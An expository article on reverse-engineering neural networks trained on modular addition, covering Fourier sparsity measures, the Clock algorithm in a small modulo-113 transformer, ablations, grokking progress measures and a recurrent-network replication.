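# Sparse Fourier structure in neural networks as evidence that learned algorithms can be reverse-engineered

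## Modular addition, the Fourier transform and what it means to reverse-engineer a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets its weights, the numbers that stay the same for every input, and each input produces activations, the intermediate results. Developers can read every weight, but a list of weights does not look like an algorithm. Reverse-engineering a network means trying to recover its algorithm from the weights and activations.

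One of the most cited successes in reverse-engineering neural networks involves a very small problem, modular addition, which means adding whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Networks that learn this task often represent the numbers with a handful of sine and cosine waves, a pattern called Fourier structure after the mathematics that splits a signal into waves. Researchers have used these waves to recover a working procedure from the weights. The best-known case is a small transformer that adds modulo 113, studied in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It is harder than it looks to tell how much such a pattern proves about a network.

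### The task and the network

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) introduces it with the example that five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, because 8 + 5 = 13, and 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. In the general task, a fixed number p replaces 12, and the network is given two inputs, a and b, and must output (a + b) mod p, a whole number from 0 to p − 1. Most studies choose a prime such as 67, 97 or 113. There are only p² possible input pairs (12,769 for p = 113), so a researcher can test a network on all of them.

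The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else, so 4 is initially no nearer to 5 than to 60. Multiplying this vector by a weight matrix selects one column of the matrix. That column is the number's embedding, the set of values that represents it from then on. Any order among the embeddings, circular or otherwise, must come from training.

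The simplest networks for the task feed the embeddings into an MLP, or multilayer perceptron. Pearce and colleagues analyze one with 24 neurons. It adds the column for a to the column for b, which gives 24 numbers, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A second weight matrix turns the result into 67 logits, one score per possible answer, and the highest score is the prediction. Without the ReLU, each answer's score would be a contribution from a plus a contribution from b, and no sum of that form can give the right answer the highest score for every pair.

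A transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, also has attention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a transformer as reading from and adding to a shared running total, the residual stream, which holds one vector for each position in the input. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions and adds in a weighted combination of what they hold. The MLP then works on each position separately. If the input is "a b =", attention has to bring a and b together at the equals sign, where the network outputs the answer. A toy network is a small one trained on one exactly defined task so that people can study all of it. It may have a single layer of attention and MLP, while language models have dozens.

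Modular addition first drew notice because of grokking, in which a network fits all its training pairs perfectly, does badly for a long time on pairs it has not seen, and then quite abruptly starts to get those right too. Pearce and colleagues stress that grokking goes away if the network's size, the amount of data or the penalty on large weights is wrong. The Fourier features appear even without grokking. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found them in networks trained on every possible pair, where grokking cannot occur because no pairs are left unseen. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) likewise found the same features in networks that grokked and in networks that learned steadily.

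### The discrete Fourier transform

Suppose every number n from 0 to p − 1 has a value xₙ attached to it, for instance the weight that connects it to one particular neuron. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites this list of p values as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency k goes through k full cycles as n runs once round the clock face. For odd p the frequencies are 1, 2, and so on up to (p − 1)/2, plus a constant term. To find how much of frequency k the list contains, multiply it entry by entry with a cosine and with a sine of that frequency, and add up:

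Cₖ = Σ xₙ cos(2πkn/p),  Sₖ = Σ xₙ sin(2πkn/p),  magnitude = √(Cₖ² + Sₖ²)

The relative values of Cₖ and Sₖ determine the wave's phase, the point in its cycle at which it starts. The transform loses no information, since it turns p values into p coefficients.

With p = 7, there are three frequencies, and the sums are short enough to do by hand. Here are two lists and their transforms.

| Values at n = 0, 1, …, 6 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
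|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

Both look irregular. The top one is in fact a pure cosine of frequency 2. Multiplying it by itself gives 1 + 0.05 + 0.81 + 0.39 + 0.39 + 0.81 + 0.05 = 3.5. Multiplying it by the cosine of frequency 1 gives 1 − 0.14 + 0.20 − 0.56 − 0.56 + 0.20 − 0.14 = 0, and frequency 3 cancels in the same way, so the spectrum is one spike. The bottom list has no dominant rhythm and its spectrum is flat. (Exactly flat, for this list. Numbers drawn at random give a ragged spectrum that is flat only on average.)

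Fourier sparsity means that a few frequencies hold nearly all the energy, the energy being the squared magnitude. With three frequencies a glance will do, but with the 56 frequencies of p = 113 it helps to have a number. One candidate is the Gini coefficient, the economists' measure of unequal wealth, with frequencies in place of people. Sort the N magnitudes from smallest to largest, c₁ to c_N, and write C for their total:

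Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (cₖ/C) · (N − k + ½)/N

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all N magnitudes are equal and 1 − 1/N when only one is nonzero, so the pure wave above scores 2/3 and a single spike among 56 frequencies scores 0.98. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen measures against six requirements, and only the Gini coefficient met them all. One requirement is that moving energy from a large coefficient to a small one must lower the score.

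The other common choice is the inverse participation ratio, which Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, borrowed from the physics of localised waves. To compute it, one scales the coefficients so that their squares sum to 1, then adds up their fourth powers. If one pools the sine and cosine of each frequency, m equally strong frequencies give 1/m, which is 1 for the pure wave and 1/3 for the flat list.

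These measures can disagree. Five equal frequencies out of 56 and five out of 11 have the same participation ratio, 0.2, but their Gini coefficients are 0.91 and 0.55. Sparsity also depends on whether one measures individual neurons or the whole layer. Gromov computes the ratio for each neuron and averages the results. In a network of He and colleagues with p = 23, each of the 512 neurons ended up with one frequency, which is as sparse as a neuron can be, but together they covered all 11 frequencies, so the layer as a whole was not sparse at all.

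### Why waves suit addition

Place each number n on a circle at the angle ωn, where ω = 2πk/p. Its coordinates are then the cosine and sine of frequency k. Adding s to the number turns the point by ωs, whatever n was:

cos(ω(n + s)) = cos(ωn) cos(ωs) − sin(ωn) sin(ωs)

The wave keeps its frequency and height, and only its phase changes. Finding the remainder doesn't require checking whether the sum has passed p, because adding p turns the point through k complete circles, back to where it was. For example, with p = 7 and k = 1, the number 5 is at 5/7 of a turn and 4 is at 4/7. Together they make 9/7 of a turn, which is the same position as 2/7, and 2 is the remainder when 5 + 4 = 9 is divided by 7.

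A network can compute its answer by scoring each candidate c with cos(ω(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. For p = 113 and k = 1, the two answers next to the correct one score 0.998, which is almost as high. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap, because the wrong answers that score close to 1 differ from one frequency to another.

Some Fourier concentration follows from the task alone and can be mistaken for a discovery about the network. If the score for an answer depends only on the sum of the inputs, a + b, then its Fourier transform along both inputs contains only components with the same frequency in a as in b. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports this concentration in a trained network and counts it as strong evidence that the system has internalised a model of modular addition. That seems too generous, because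 a lookup table with the right answer for every pair has the same symmetry and would pass the same test. The table would fail a test of sparsity, since its score is 1 at the right answer and 0 elsewhere, which gives equal energy at every frequency, whereas the network uses only a small number of frequencies.

### Four claims of rising strength

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse-engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. They also complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. A clean spike on a plot invites exactly that. Someone who reports Fourier structure in a network could be claiming any of the following, each harder to establish than the one above it:

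- The network's representation of numbers is periodic.
- The network's output depends on the periodic part.
- A description covers every step from input to output.
- The description guarantees the behaviour.

To detect periodicity, it is enough to Fourier transform the weights or to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from a network's activations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trains probes on the language model Llama, using sums a + b of numbers up to 199. For every period T from 1 to 150, it fits one linear formula that predicts sin(2π(a + b)/T) from the activations and another that predicts the cosine. The variance explained, which is the share of the variation in a quantity that a formula reproduces, is high at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 from about the fifteenth layer on. This shows that the activations contain the periodic information, but not that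 Llama uses it to add, since probes can succeed, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

Periodicity alone implies very little. Pearce and colleagues describe a small network with periodic embeddings that began to generalise but then switched to memorising its training pairs. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in counts of how often each number occurs in a body of text, with no network involved.

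Showing that a network depends on particular frequencies requires intervening in its computation. An ablation does this by removing or replacing part of the computation and measuring the effect on performance. A frequency is necessary if accuracy collapses when it is removed, and a set of frequencies is sufficient if accuracy holds when all the others are removed. The few frequencies on which a network relies in this way are its key frequencies. Any large deletion can do damage, so a control is useful. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which uses p = 31, removes or keeps the frequencies with the strongest first-layer weights and compares the result with that for randomly drawn frequencies, over 20 draws per network.

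Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that even a well-controlled ablation shows only how a particular edit affects a particular behaviour on the inputs tested. It does not show that the edited part is the mechanism, or that the effect carries over to other inputs. Whether the effect carries over is hardly a concern for modular addition, because one can run all p² inputs, but it is the main difficulty for a language model.

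A complete description has to explain how the embeddings represent the numbers, how the middle of the network combines them, and how the network produces the logits. Ablating frequencies cannot establish such a description, because different procedures can use the same frequencies. The usual evidence is the share of variance explained at each stage. Some variance is always left unexplained, and how little counts as complete is a matter of judgement. Gromov instead wrote down formulas for weights that solve the task and showed that training produces nearly the same waves. Gromov calls this "complete interpretability", although the trained network was measurably less sparse than the formula.

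A guarantee needs something like a compact proof, which turns an explanation into a lower bound on accuracy that takes less computation to check than running every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), better explanations yield tighter bounds and shorter proofs, so the proof also measures the quality of the explanation.

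The published cases differ in which of these claims they support, and an abstract's wording is a poor guide to which ones. For example, Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" their networks. Their evidence of periodicity, closely fitting formulas and ablations is substantial, but it includes no guarantee.

### From toy networks to large ones

People most want to understand frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Much of the case for expecting success on toy networks to extend to them rests on universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out one computation. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained a transformer and two MLPs with different nonlinear functions on addition modulo 97, and measured how much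 of the embeddings' energy lay in the top five frequencies. The embeddings of all three were highly sparse, which the paper calls a universal property. But the comparison used one random seed per network, and sparse embeddings don't show whether the three networks use their frequencies in the same way. Pearce and colleagues mention MLPs whose inputs treat a and b differently and whose representations are less circular.

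To add modulo p, a person would add the numbers and then subtract p if necessary. The transformer used a different method, which researchers understood only in retrospect. They still recovered it, which is a further reason for optimism because it suggests that unfamiliar algorithms are not out of reach in principle. Pearce and colleagues compare modular addition to the fruit fly in biology and suggest using simple networks to explain obscure parts of larger ones.

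Nanda and colleagues are more cautious about their own result. The analysis took a lot of manual work on a network that solves one task with one circuit, and larger models have many circuits for much harder tasks. Sharkey and colleagues fear that relying on toy networks will favor methods that fail on other networks. The Fourier transform also suited this task because modular addition has an exact circular symmetry, and mathematicians already knew which functions go with it. That may not be true of other tasks, and nobody knows the equivalent functions for writing an essay or planning an attack on a computer system.

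How far the toy results apply to language models therefore depends on why the waves appear. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) separates the reverse question of which circuit a trained network implements from the forward question of why training produces it, and notes that training need not find waves just because they can represent the task. If the waves appear because of the task's symmetry, the toy results apply mostly to tasks with a symmetry. There is more reason to look for recoverable algorithms in a language model if the waves appear because training tends to favour compact solutions wherever it can find them.

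## A small transformer that adds modulo 113

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, they trained two-layer transformers to fill in the missing entries of operation tables, such as the table of all quotients modulo 97. In their most extreme run, the network saw half of that table. It fitted those entries almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get the other half right. They ran this one without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, to show how late generalisation can begin. On another table, weight decay more than halved the data a network needed to generalise, compared with most of the other changes they tried.

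Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition modulo 97. The numbers formed a ring in which each step adds 8. A wave of frequency 12 would produce this ring, since 12 × 8 = 96, one short of 97. They saw that the network had learned the circular structure of the task, but they did not work out how it computes its answers.

Nanda and Lieberum (2022) reverse-engineered this transformer in the post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Lieberum reduced the set-up to a single layer and noticed that activations throughout the network were periodic. Nanda then worked out the algorithm, which he had not known beforehand, from the weights. With three co-authors, they turned the post into the paper on progress measures and presented it at ICLR 2023, a major machine-learning conference.

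Nanda and colleagues' main network has roughly 225,000 weights, in one layer with a residual stream 128 numbers wide, four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. Each head computes its own attention weights and moves its own information. The input is "a b =", and the network produces its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 pairs, about 3,830 of them, and tested it on the rest. Training used a weight decay of 1 and ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes over the training pairs. The network fitted its training pairs early, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

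Much of the evidence concerns the network's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, averaged over pairs. Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73. After training, the network's test loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it gave the right answer a probability of nearly 1 on practically every pair.

### The algorithm

Write ωₖ for 2πk/113, where k is one of the network's key frequencies. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does the following.

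1. The embedding turns a into cos(ωₖa) and sin(ωₖa), and b into cos(ωₖb) and sin(ωₖb), for each key frequency.
2. Attention and the MLP combine these into a cosine and a sine of the sum:
 cos(ωₖ(a + b)) = cos(ωₖa) cos(ωₖb) − sin(ωₖa) sin(ωₖb)
 sin(ωₖ(a + b)) = sin(ωₖa) cos(ωₖb) + cos(ωₖa) sin(ωₖb)
3. The output weights score every candidate answer c:
 cos(ωₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(ωₖ(a + b)) cos(ωₖc) + sin(ωₖ(a + b)) sin(ωₖc)
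4. The scores for the different frequencies add up to the logit for c.

Most of this is easy for a network. The embedding is a lookup table, so it can hold any list of 113 values, including a sampled wave. In the scoring formula, cos(ωₖc) and sin(ωₖc) are fixed numbers for each candidate c, so the network can store them as weights. The hard part is multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b, because both factors change with the input and multiplying by a matrix only produces weighted sums of the inputs.

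Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication because the network adds two angles by multiplying their sines and cosines (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). It later became known as the Clock algorithm, a name that comes from Zhong and colleagues. They also found a different solution, the Pizza algorithm, which started a dispute about which of the two algorithms such networks use (*The Discrete-Log Clock*, 2026).

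If a = 50 and b = 80, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. At frequency 14, the number n sits at 14n/113 of a turn. Leaving out whole turns, 50 is at 22/113 and 80 is at 103/113. These add up to 125/113, which is the same position as 12/113. The number 17 is also at 12/113, since 14 × 17 = 238 = 2 × 113 + 12, so it scores 1. But 25, which is wrong by 8, is right next to it at 11/113 and scores 0.998.

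The network's other frequencies separate the two numbers more clearly. At frequency 35, the number 17 is at 30/113 of a turn and 25 is at 84/113, almost on the opposite side of the circle, so 25 scores −0.990. The main network has the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Frequency | Right answer | Wrong by 8 | Wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
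| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

(The paper's appendix mistakenly gives −0.56 for the last entry in the row for frequency 52.) With all five frequencies, no wrong answer scores higher than the one that is off by 16, and the right answer leads it by 2.41. With frequency 14 alone, the right answer leads the best wrong answer by less than 0.002.

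The size of the lead matters because the network turns differences between logits into probabilities. To reach a loss like 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the right answer needs a lead of about 16. Five waves can provide that with a height of about 7 each, while a single wave would need a height of more than 10,000. Weight decay heavily penalizes the large weights this would require.

### Reading the algorithm off the weights

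Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the embedding across the 113 numbers and found that only six of the 56 frequencies were appreciably large (14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Frequency 31 plays no visible part later in the network, and the other five are the key frequencies. The logits are also sparse. As functions of a and b, they could contain 12,769 Fourier components, but only 20 are significantly large, the four products of sines and cosines at each key frequency. This sparsity is unlikely to be due to chance, but so far it shows only that the network represents numbers periodically.

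The output end gives better evidence. Apart from a minor side route, only matrix multiplications stand between the 512 neurons and the 113 logits, so one can merge them into a single matrix and examine it directly. This matrix could respond to as many as 113 independent patterns of neuron activity, but it responds to hardly more than ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. It therefore has approximately rank 10, and the remainder after subtracting those ten patterns is less than 0.55% of the matrix in size.

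If the network runs the Clock algorithm, the neurons should feed cos(ωₖ(a + b)) or sin(ωₖ(a + b)) into each of these ten channels. Nanda and colleagues computed each channel's contents for all pairs, and the predicted wave explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance, depending on the channel. The waves for frequencies 42 and 52 are about one and a half times as high as the other three, so the equal weights in the table above are a simplification.

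They then fitted all 113 × 113 × 113 logits, about 1.4 million numbers, with the Clock formula, which has only five adjustable values, one height per frequency. The formula explained 95% of the variance. When they replaced the network's logits with the formula's values, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

This fit is strong evidence about the last part of the computation. It is weaker evidence about how the network computes the waves in a + b, because any procedure that delivers those waves to the output weights would produce the same fit. Determining how the network computes them requires examining the attention heads and individual neurons.

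### Where the multiplication happens

Attention can multiply, because a head's attention weights depend on the input and the head then applies them to information that also depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that each head's attention to a follows a simple pattern at a single frequency:

attention to a ≈ 0.5 + α(cos ωa − cos ωb) + β(sin ωa − sin ωb)

This explains at least 97.9% of the variance for every head. Practically all the remaining attention goes to b, and less than half a percent to the equals sign. Suppose now that a head copies cos ωa from the first position and cos ωb from the second, and leave out the sine terms. Its output is

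½(cos ωa + cos ωb) + α(cos ωa − cos ωb)²

Multiplying out the square gives, among other things, −2α cos ωa cos ωb, which is one of the products that the Clock algorithm needs.

Two heads work like this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two heads both follow frequency 42, but with opposite signs, so when one attends less to a, the other attends more by the same amount. Since they also copy nearly the same information, the variation cancels, and together they add the waves for a and b at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads compensate by amplifying it. Because attention makes no products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, those have to come from the ReLU in the MLP.

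For 433 of the 512 neurons, more than 85% of the variance in activation is explained by a formula with a constant, waves in a, waves in b and products of these waves, all at one frequency. These neurons fall into five groups, one per key frequency. The group for frequency 14 has 44 neurons. The weights from each group to the logits contain only that group's frequency, so the network runs five small circuits in parallel, and the output weights add up their scores.

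A single neuron computes a mixture of waves rather than a clean cos(ωₖ(a + b)). *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* gives the approximate formula for one neuron in the group for frequency 42. Rearranging the formula's product terms gives a wave in a + b and a smaller wave in a − b, which doesn't help with addition. The formula also contains larger waves in a alone and in b alone. The waves other than the one in a + b mostly cancel when the output weights combine the neurons in the group.

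### Ablations

A formula can fit well and still miss the part that matters, so Nanda and colleagues tested the fitted formulas by replacing the 433 neurons with them and leaving the other neurons alone. The loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. When they kept only each neuron's waves in a + b at the key frequencies, the loss fell by 77%.

They also removed frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss substantially, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm. That contrast is weak evidence by itself, because the other frequencies hold so little energy that removing one should change little. Stronger evidence came from removing all 51 together, which left 40 of the 12,769 Fourier components and cut the loss by 70%, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. Experiments on the neurons gave a matching result. Keeping only the ten patterns of activity that the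 output matrix responds to halved the loss, and removing just those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

The loss was already tiny before the drops of 70% and 77%, and the network was already right on nearly every pair. Nanda and colleagues treat increases by a similar factor as negligible. To merge the output weights into one matrix, they ignored a connection that lets information bypass the MLP, although deleting it makes the loss nearly four times as large without changing accuracy. The improvements are therefore poor evidence that the formulas are better than the network. The ablations do establish that the five frequencies are necessary and together sufficient for the network's answers.

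These five frequencies are specific to this run. Four networks that started from other random weights ended up with three or four key frequencies each, for example 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one and 40, 44 and 53 in another, and they passed the same tests. Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of data, the modulus and the number of layers, and concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some variation of the algorithm.

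In all but one of these further networks, the Clock formula explains between 84% and 99% of the variance in the logits. In the exception, which was trained on 80% of the pairs, it explains only 63.9%, though that network is as accurate as the others. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, instead of weight decay did not have sparse embeddings.

### Watching the algorithm form

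Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look back through training to find when it had appeared. Test accuracy is a poor guide because it stays low for thousands of epochs and then jumps. They therefore used their ablations to define two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the jump.

Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the terms that make up waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It shows how well the network would do with the Clock algorithm alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies from the logits. The idea is that memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies, so removing the key ones should have little effect on a network that has memorised its training pairs but should make one that depends on the Clock algorithm fail.

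| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Total squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | rise |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high | fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly | fall sharply |

During circuit formation, the network keeps getting its training pairs right and unseen pairs wrong, but the rise in excluded loss shows that its right answers depend more and more on the key frequencies. The memorised part still interferes with its answers to unseen pairs. Test loss drops only when weight decay has gradually removed that part, well after the network has formed the Clock circuit.

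Several results support this role for weight decay. Without it or some other form of regularisation, the network never generalised, and in a run without it the excluded loss did not rise either. The amount of data also matters. Networks that saw 60% or more of the pairs generalised at once, while those that saw 10% or 20% had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Power and colleagues had found that, on one of their tables, cutting the training data by 1% increased the time to generalise by 40% to 50%.

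The boundaries between the phases are partly a matter of judgement. The original post by Nanda and Lieberum describes the Clock circuit as still forming rapidly between epochs 8,000 and 12,000, which overlaps with the cleanup, and He and colleagues, who study two-layer networks, count two stages of generalisation after memorisation. A more serious limitation is that both progress measures can only be computed after training, because one needs the finished network to know which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

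*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) partly avoids this problem. It trains a transformer with the same layout but a different training rule on 20% of the pairs, and uses only the training data to pick the eight frequencies with the most energy. A simple readout restricted to those frequencies was ahead of the full network on unseen pairs in all ten runs, by a median of about 700 updates. The network's own logits, restricted to the same frequencies, had a similar lead. This fits the account of cleanup, because the restriction adds no information and only removes memorised terms.

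Even networks that never generalise may contain usable structure. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes MLPs trained on modular addition with so many wrong labels that they got only 0.40% of pairs right. The researchers read the phases of the waves out of the weights and built idealised networks with the same phases, which reached 95.8% accuracy. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. The 95.8% somewhat overstates what the original networks had learned, because the researchers supplied the clean waves themselves, but random phases would not have worked.

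### What "fully reverse engineer" left out

The single-frequency formulas do not cover 79 of the 512 neurons, about 15% of the MLP. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* mentions a group of neurons that belong to no particular frequency and are active on every input, so the ReLU never changes their values. Nanda was not sure why such neurons are useful. They may well make up much of the 79.

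The explanation is also thin at the point where the algorithm needs it most. A ReLU does not multiply, and yet it has to supply all the products at three of the five key frequencies. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* offers a numerical approximation:

ReLU(0.5 + cos ωa + cos ωb) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos ωa + 0.695 cos ωb + 0.43 cos ωa cos ωb

The last term is the kind of product the network needs, but the approximation is rough. When both cosines are 1, it gives 2.53 where the ReLU gives 2.5. When one is 1 and the other is −1, it gives 0.28 where the ReLU gives 0.5, and when both are −1, it gives −0.25 where the ReLU gives 0. These errors must somehow largely cancel across the neurons of a group. The post calls the details "highly convoluted" and leaves them to a notebook. So there is good evidence that the MLP produces the right products, but no compact account of how. Later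 researchers tried to supply one by treating the ReLU layer as a form of numerical integration.

*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) applies a finer test to the saved copies of this network. It measures how the wave that the neurons produce for a + b responds to a small shift in the embedding of a. Under an exact Clock algorithm, that response would be a rotation, perhaps with uniform stretching. The paper finds responses that distort shapes and in places flip them, which a rotation never does. The Clock formula can therefore closely describe the network's logits without describing each step that produces them.

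Smaller questions remain open. Nobody knows why frequency 31 is in the embedding if the rest of the network does not use it. When Nanda and Lieberum let the training run continue, there was another small change around epoch 43,000, when the network began attending to the equals sign, and they did not investigate it. They also did not explain how the network memorises, although the reasoning behind excluded loss depends on that mechanism.

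Reverse-engineering the network took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues think that larger models will require automated methods. Training is much faster. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) repeated the full 40,000 epochs in 3.7 minutes on one graphics card. In a later review of the post, Nanda was proud of the work as a proof that reverse-engineering is possible, but wrote that people overrate it. The techniques are specific to modular addition, some details of even this network remain unclear, and people underestimate how much harder it is to reverse-engineer a real language model, even one with a single layer.

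## Recurrent, diffusion and other networks trained on the same task

The transformer that adds modulo 113 may have learned its algorithm because of a feature specific to transformers, such as the two attention heads that multiply waves in a by waves in b. One way to test this is to train other kinds of network on the same sums.

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, used a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one item at a time and has no attention. It keeps a state, here a list of 256 numbers, and updates it after every item:

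new state = tanh(W₁ · item + W₂ · old state)

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The input is again "a b =", so the network updates its state three times. An unembedding matrix then turns the final state into 113 logits. Rangamani trained the network on a random 30% of the pairs, with weight decay, and its test loss reached zero after around 4,000 epochs.

Nearly all the energy in the embedding, the state after each item and the unembedding lies in the same six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. The embedding and unembedding are separate matrices, and nothing in the set-up requires them to use the same frequencies, so the match suggests that the whole computation uses the same waves.

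### Low rank and Fourier sparsity

Rangamani also examined the weights with the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how strongly the input matches a fixed pattern v, and outputs a second pattern u in proportion. The singular values σ are the strengths of the parts, in descending order, and the rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. A trained matrix rarely has singular values of exactly zero, so Rangamani counted how many parts each matrix needs for the network to stay at 100% accuracy.

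| Matrix | Parts needed | Their share of all singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 12 | 85.4% |
| Item to state (W₁) | 12 | 91.4% |
| State to state (W₂) | 32 | 89.4% |
| Unembedding | 12 | 95.5% |

(Rangamani calls these shares energy but sums the singular values rather than their squares. Summing the squares, the more usual definition, would give higher shares.) With only the leftover parts, accuracy falls to 0.885%, or one in 113, the same as guessing.

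The rank of 12 follows from the six frequencies, just as the transformer's rank of about 10 followed from its five. If each frequency has two fixed lists of 256 numbers, and the weights for answer c are the sum over frequencies of cos(ωₖc) times the first list and sin(ωₖc) times the second, then the weights for all 113 answers are built from the same twelve lists and the matrix has rank 12. Each frequency needs both lists because a cosine has the same value at c and at 113 − c, so cosines alone would give those two answers the same weights. When Rangamani trained further networks on 30% to 70% of the pairs, they used six to eight frequencies, and the rank of these three matrices was always twice that number.

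Low rank does not imply sparse Fourier structure, because a matrix of rank 12 can consist of any twelve patterns, periodic or not. One still has to look at the patterns. In the unembedding they come in six pairs, each dominated by a single frequency. In the other matrices, the patterns mix frequencies. The strongest pattern in the embedding, for instance, combines frequency 47 with a good deal of frequency 29. The embedding is no less sparse for this, since the decomposition sorts patterns by strength and need not separate frequencies. But one can cleanly remove a frequency only at the unembedding, because removing the parts related to one frequency in an earlier matrix weakens the others too.

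### Removing frequencies

Rangamani removed the frequencies from the unembedding, first one at a time and then cumulatively. The last column below, calculated from the Clock formula, shows how far the right answer would lead the best wrong one if the remaining waves were perfect and equally high. With all six frequencies, the lead would be 3.07.

| Frequency removed | Accuracy without it | Accuracy without it and those above it | Ideal lead with what remains |
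|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% | 1.16 |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.97 |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% | 0.84 |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% | 0.04 |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% | 0.002 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% | none |

The network is redundant, since one frequency is enough in principle. The others widen the correct answer's lead, as in the transformer. With frequency 20 alone, the lead is so small that slight flaws in the wave or the output weights can overturn it. Accuracy falls most steeply, from 87.3% to 28.3%, just where the ideal lead collapses.

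Rangamani's figures don't show that the recurrent network is more robust than the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues, because the two studies used different measures. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one key frequency did substantial harm, but they measured loss, which rises as soon as the right answer's lead over the others shrinks. Rangamani measured accuracy, which changes only when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

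### Is the description complete?

To test whether the network runs the Clock algorithm, Rangamani projected the final state onto the patterns in the unembedding and fitted the result with a cosine and a sine of ωₖ(a + b). The errors range from 0.33% to 1.69%, and only frequencies 15 and 20 exceed 1%. This is good evidence that waves in a + b are present when the network produces its answer. Rangamani concludes that the analysis gives "a complete description" of how a recurrent network does modular addition.

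That goes too far because, as with the transformer, the fit covers only the end of the computation, and the paper doesn't explain how the network multiplies.

For tanh the question is harder than for ReLU. Near zero, tanh(u) is roughly u − u³/3. If u is cos ωa + cos ωb, the cubic term yields waves in 2a + b and a + 2b, but none in a + b. The network needs a squared term, and tanh has one only away from zero. With a constant offset d, and t = tanh d,

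tanh(d + u) ≈ t + (1 − t²)u − t(1 − t²)u²

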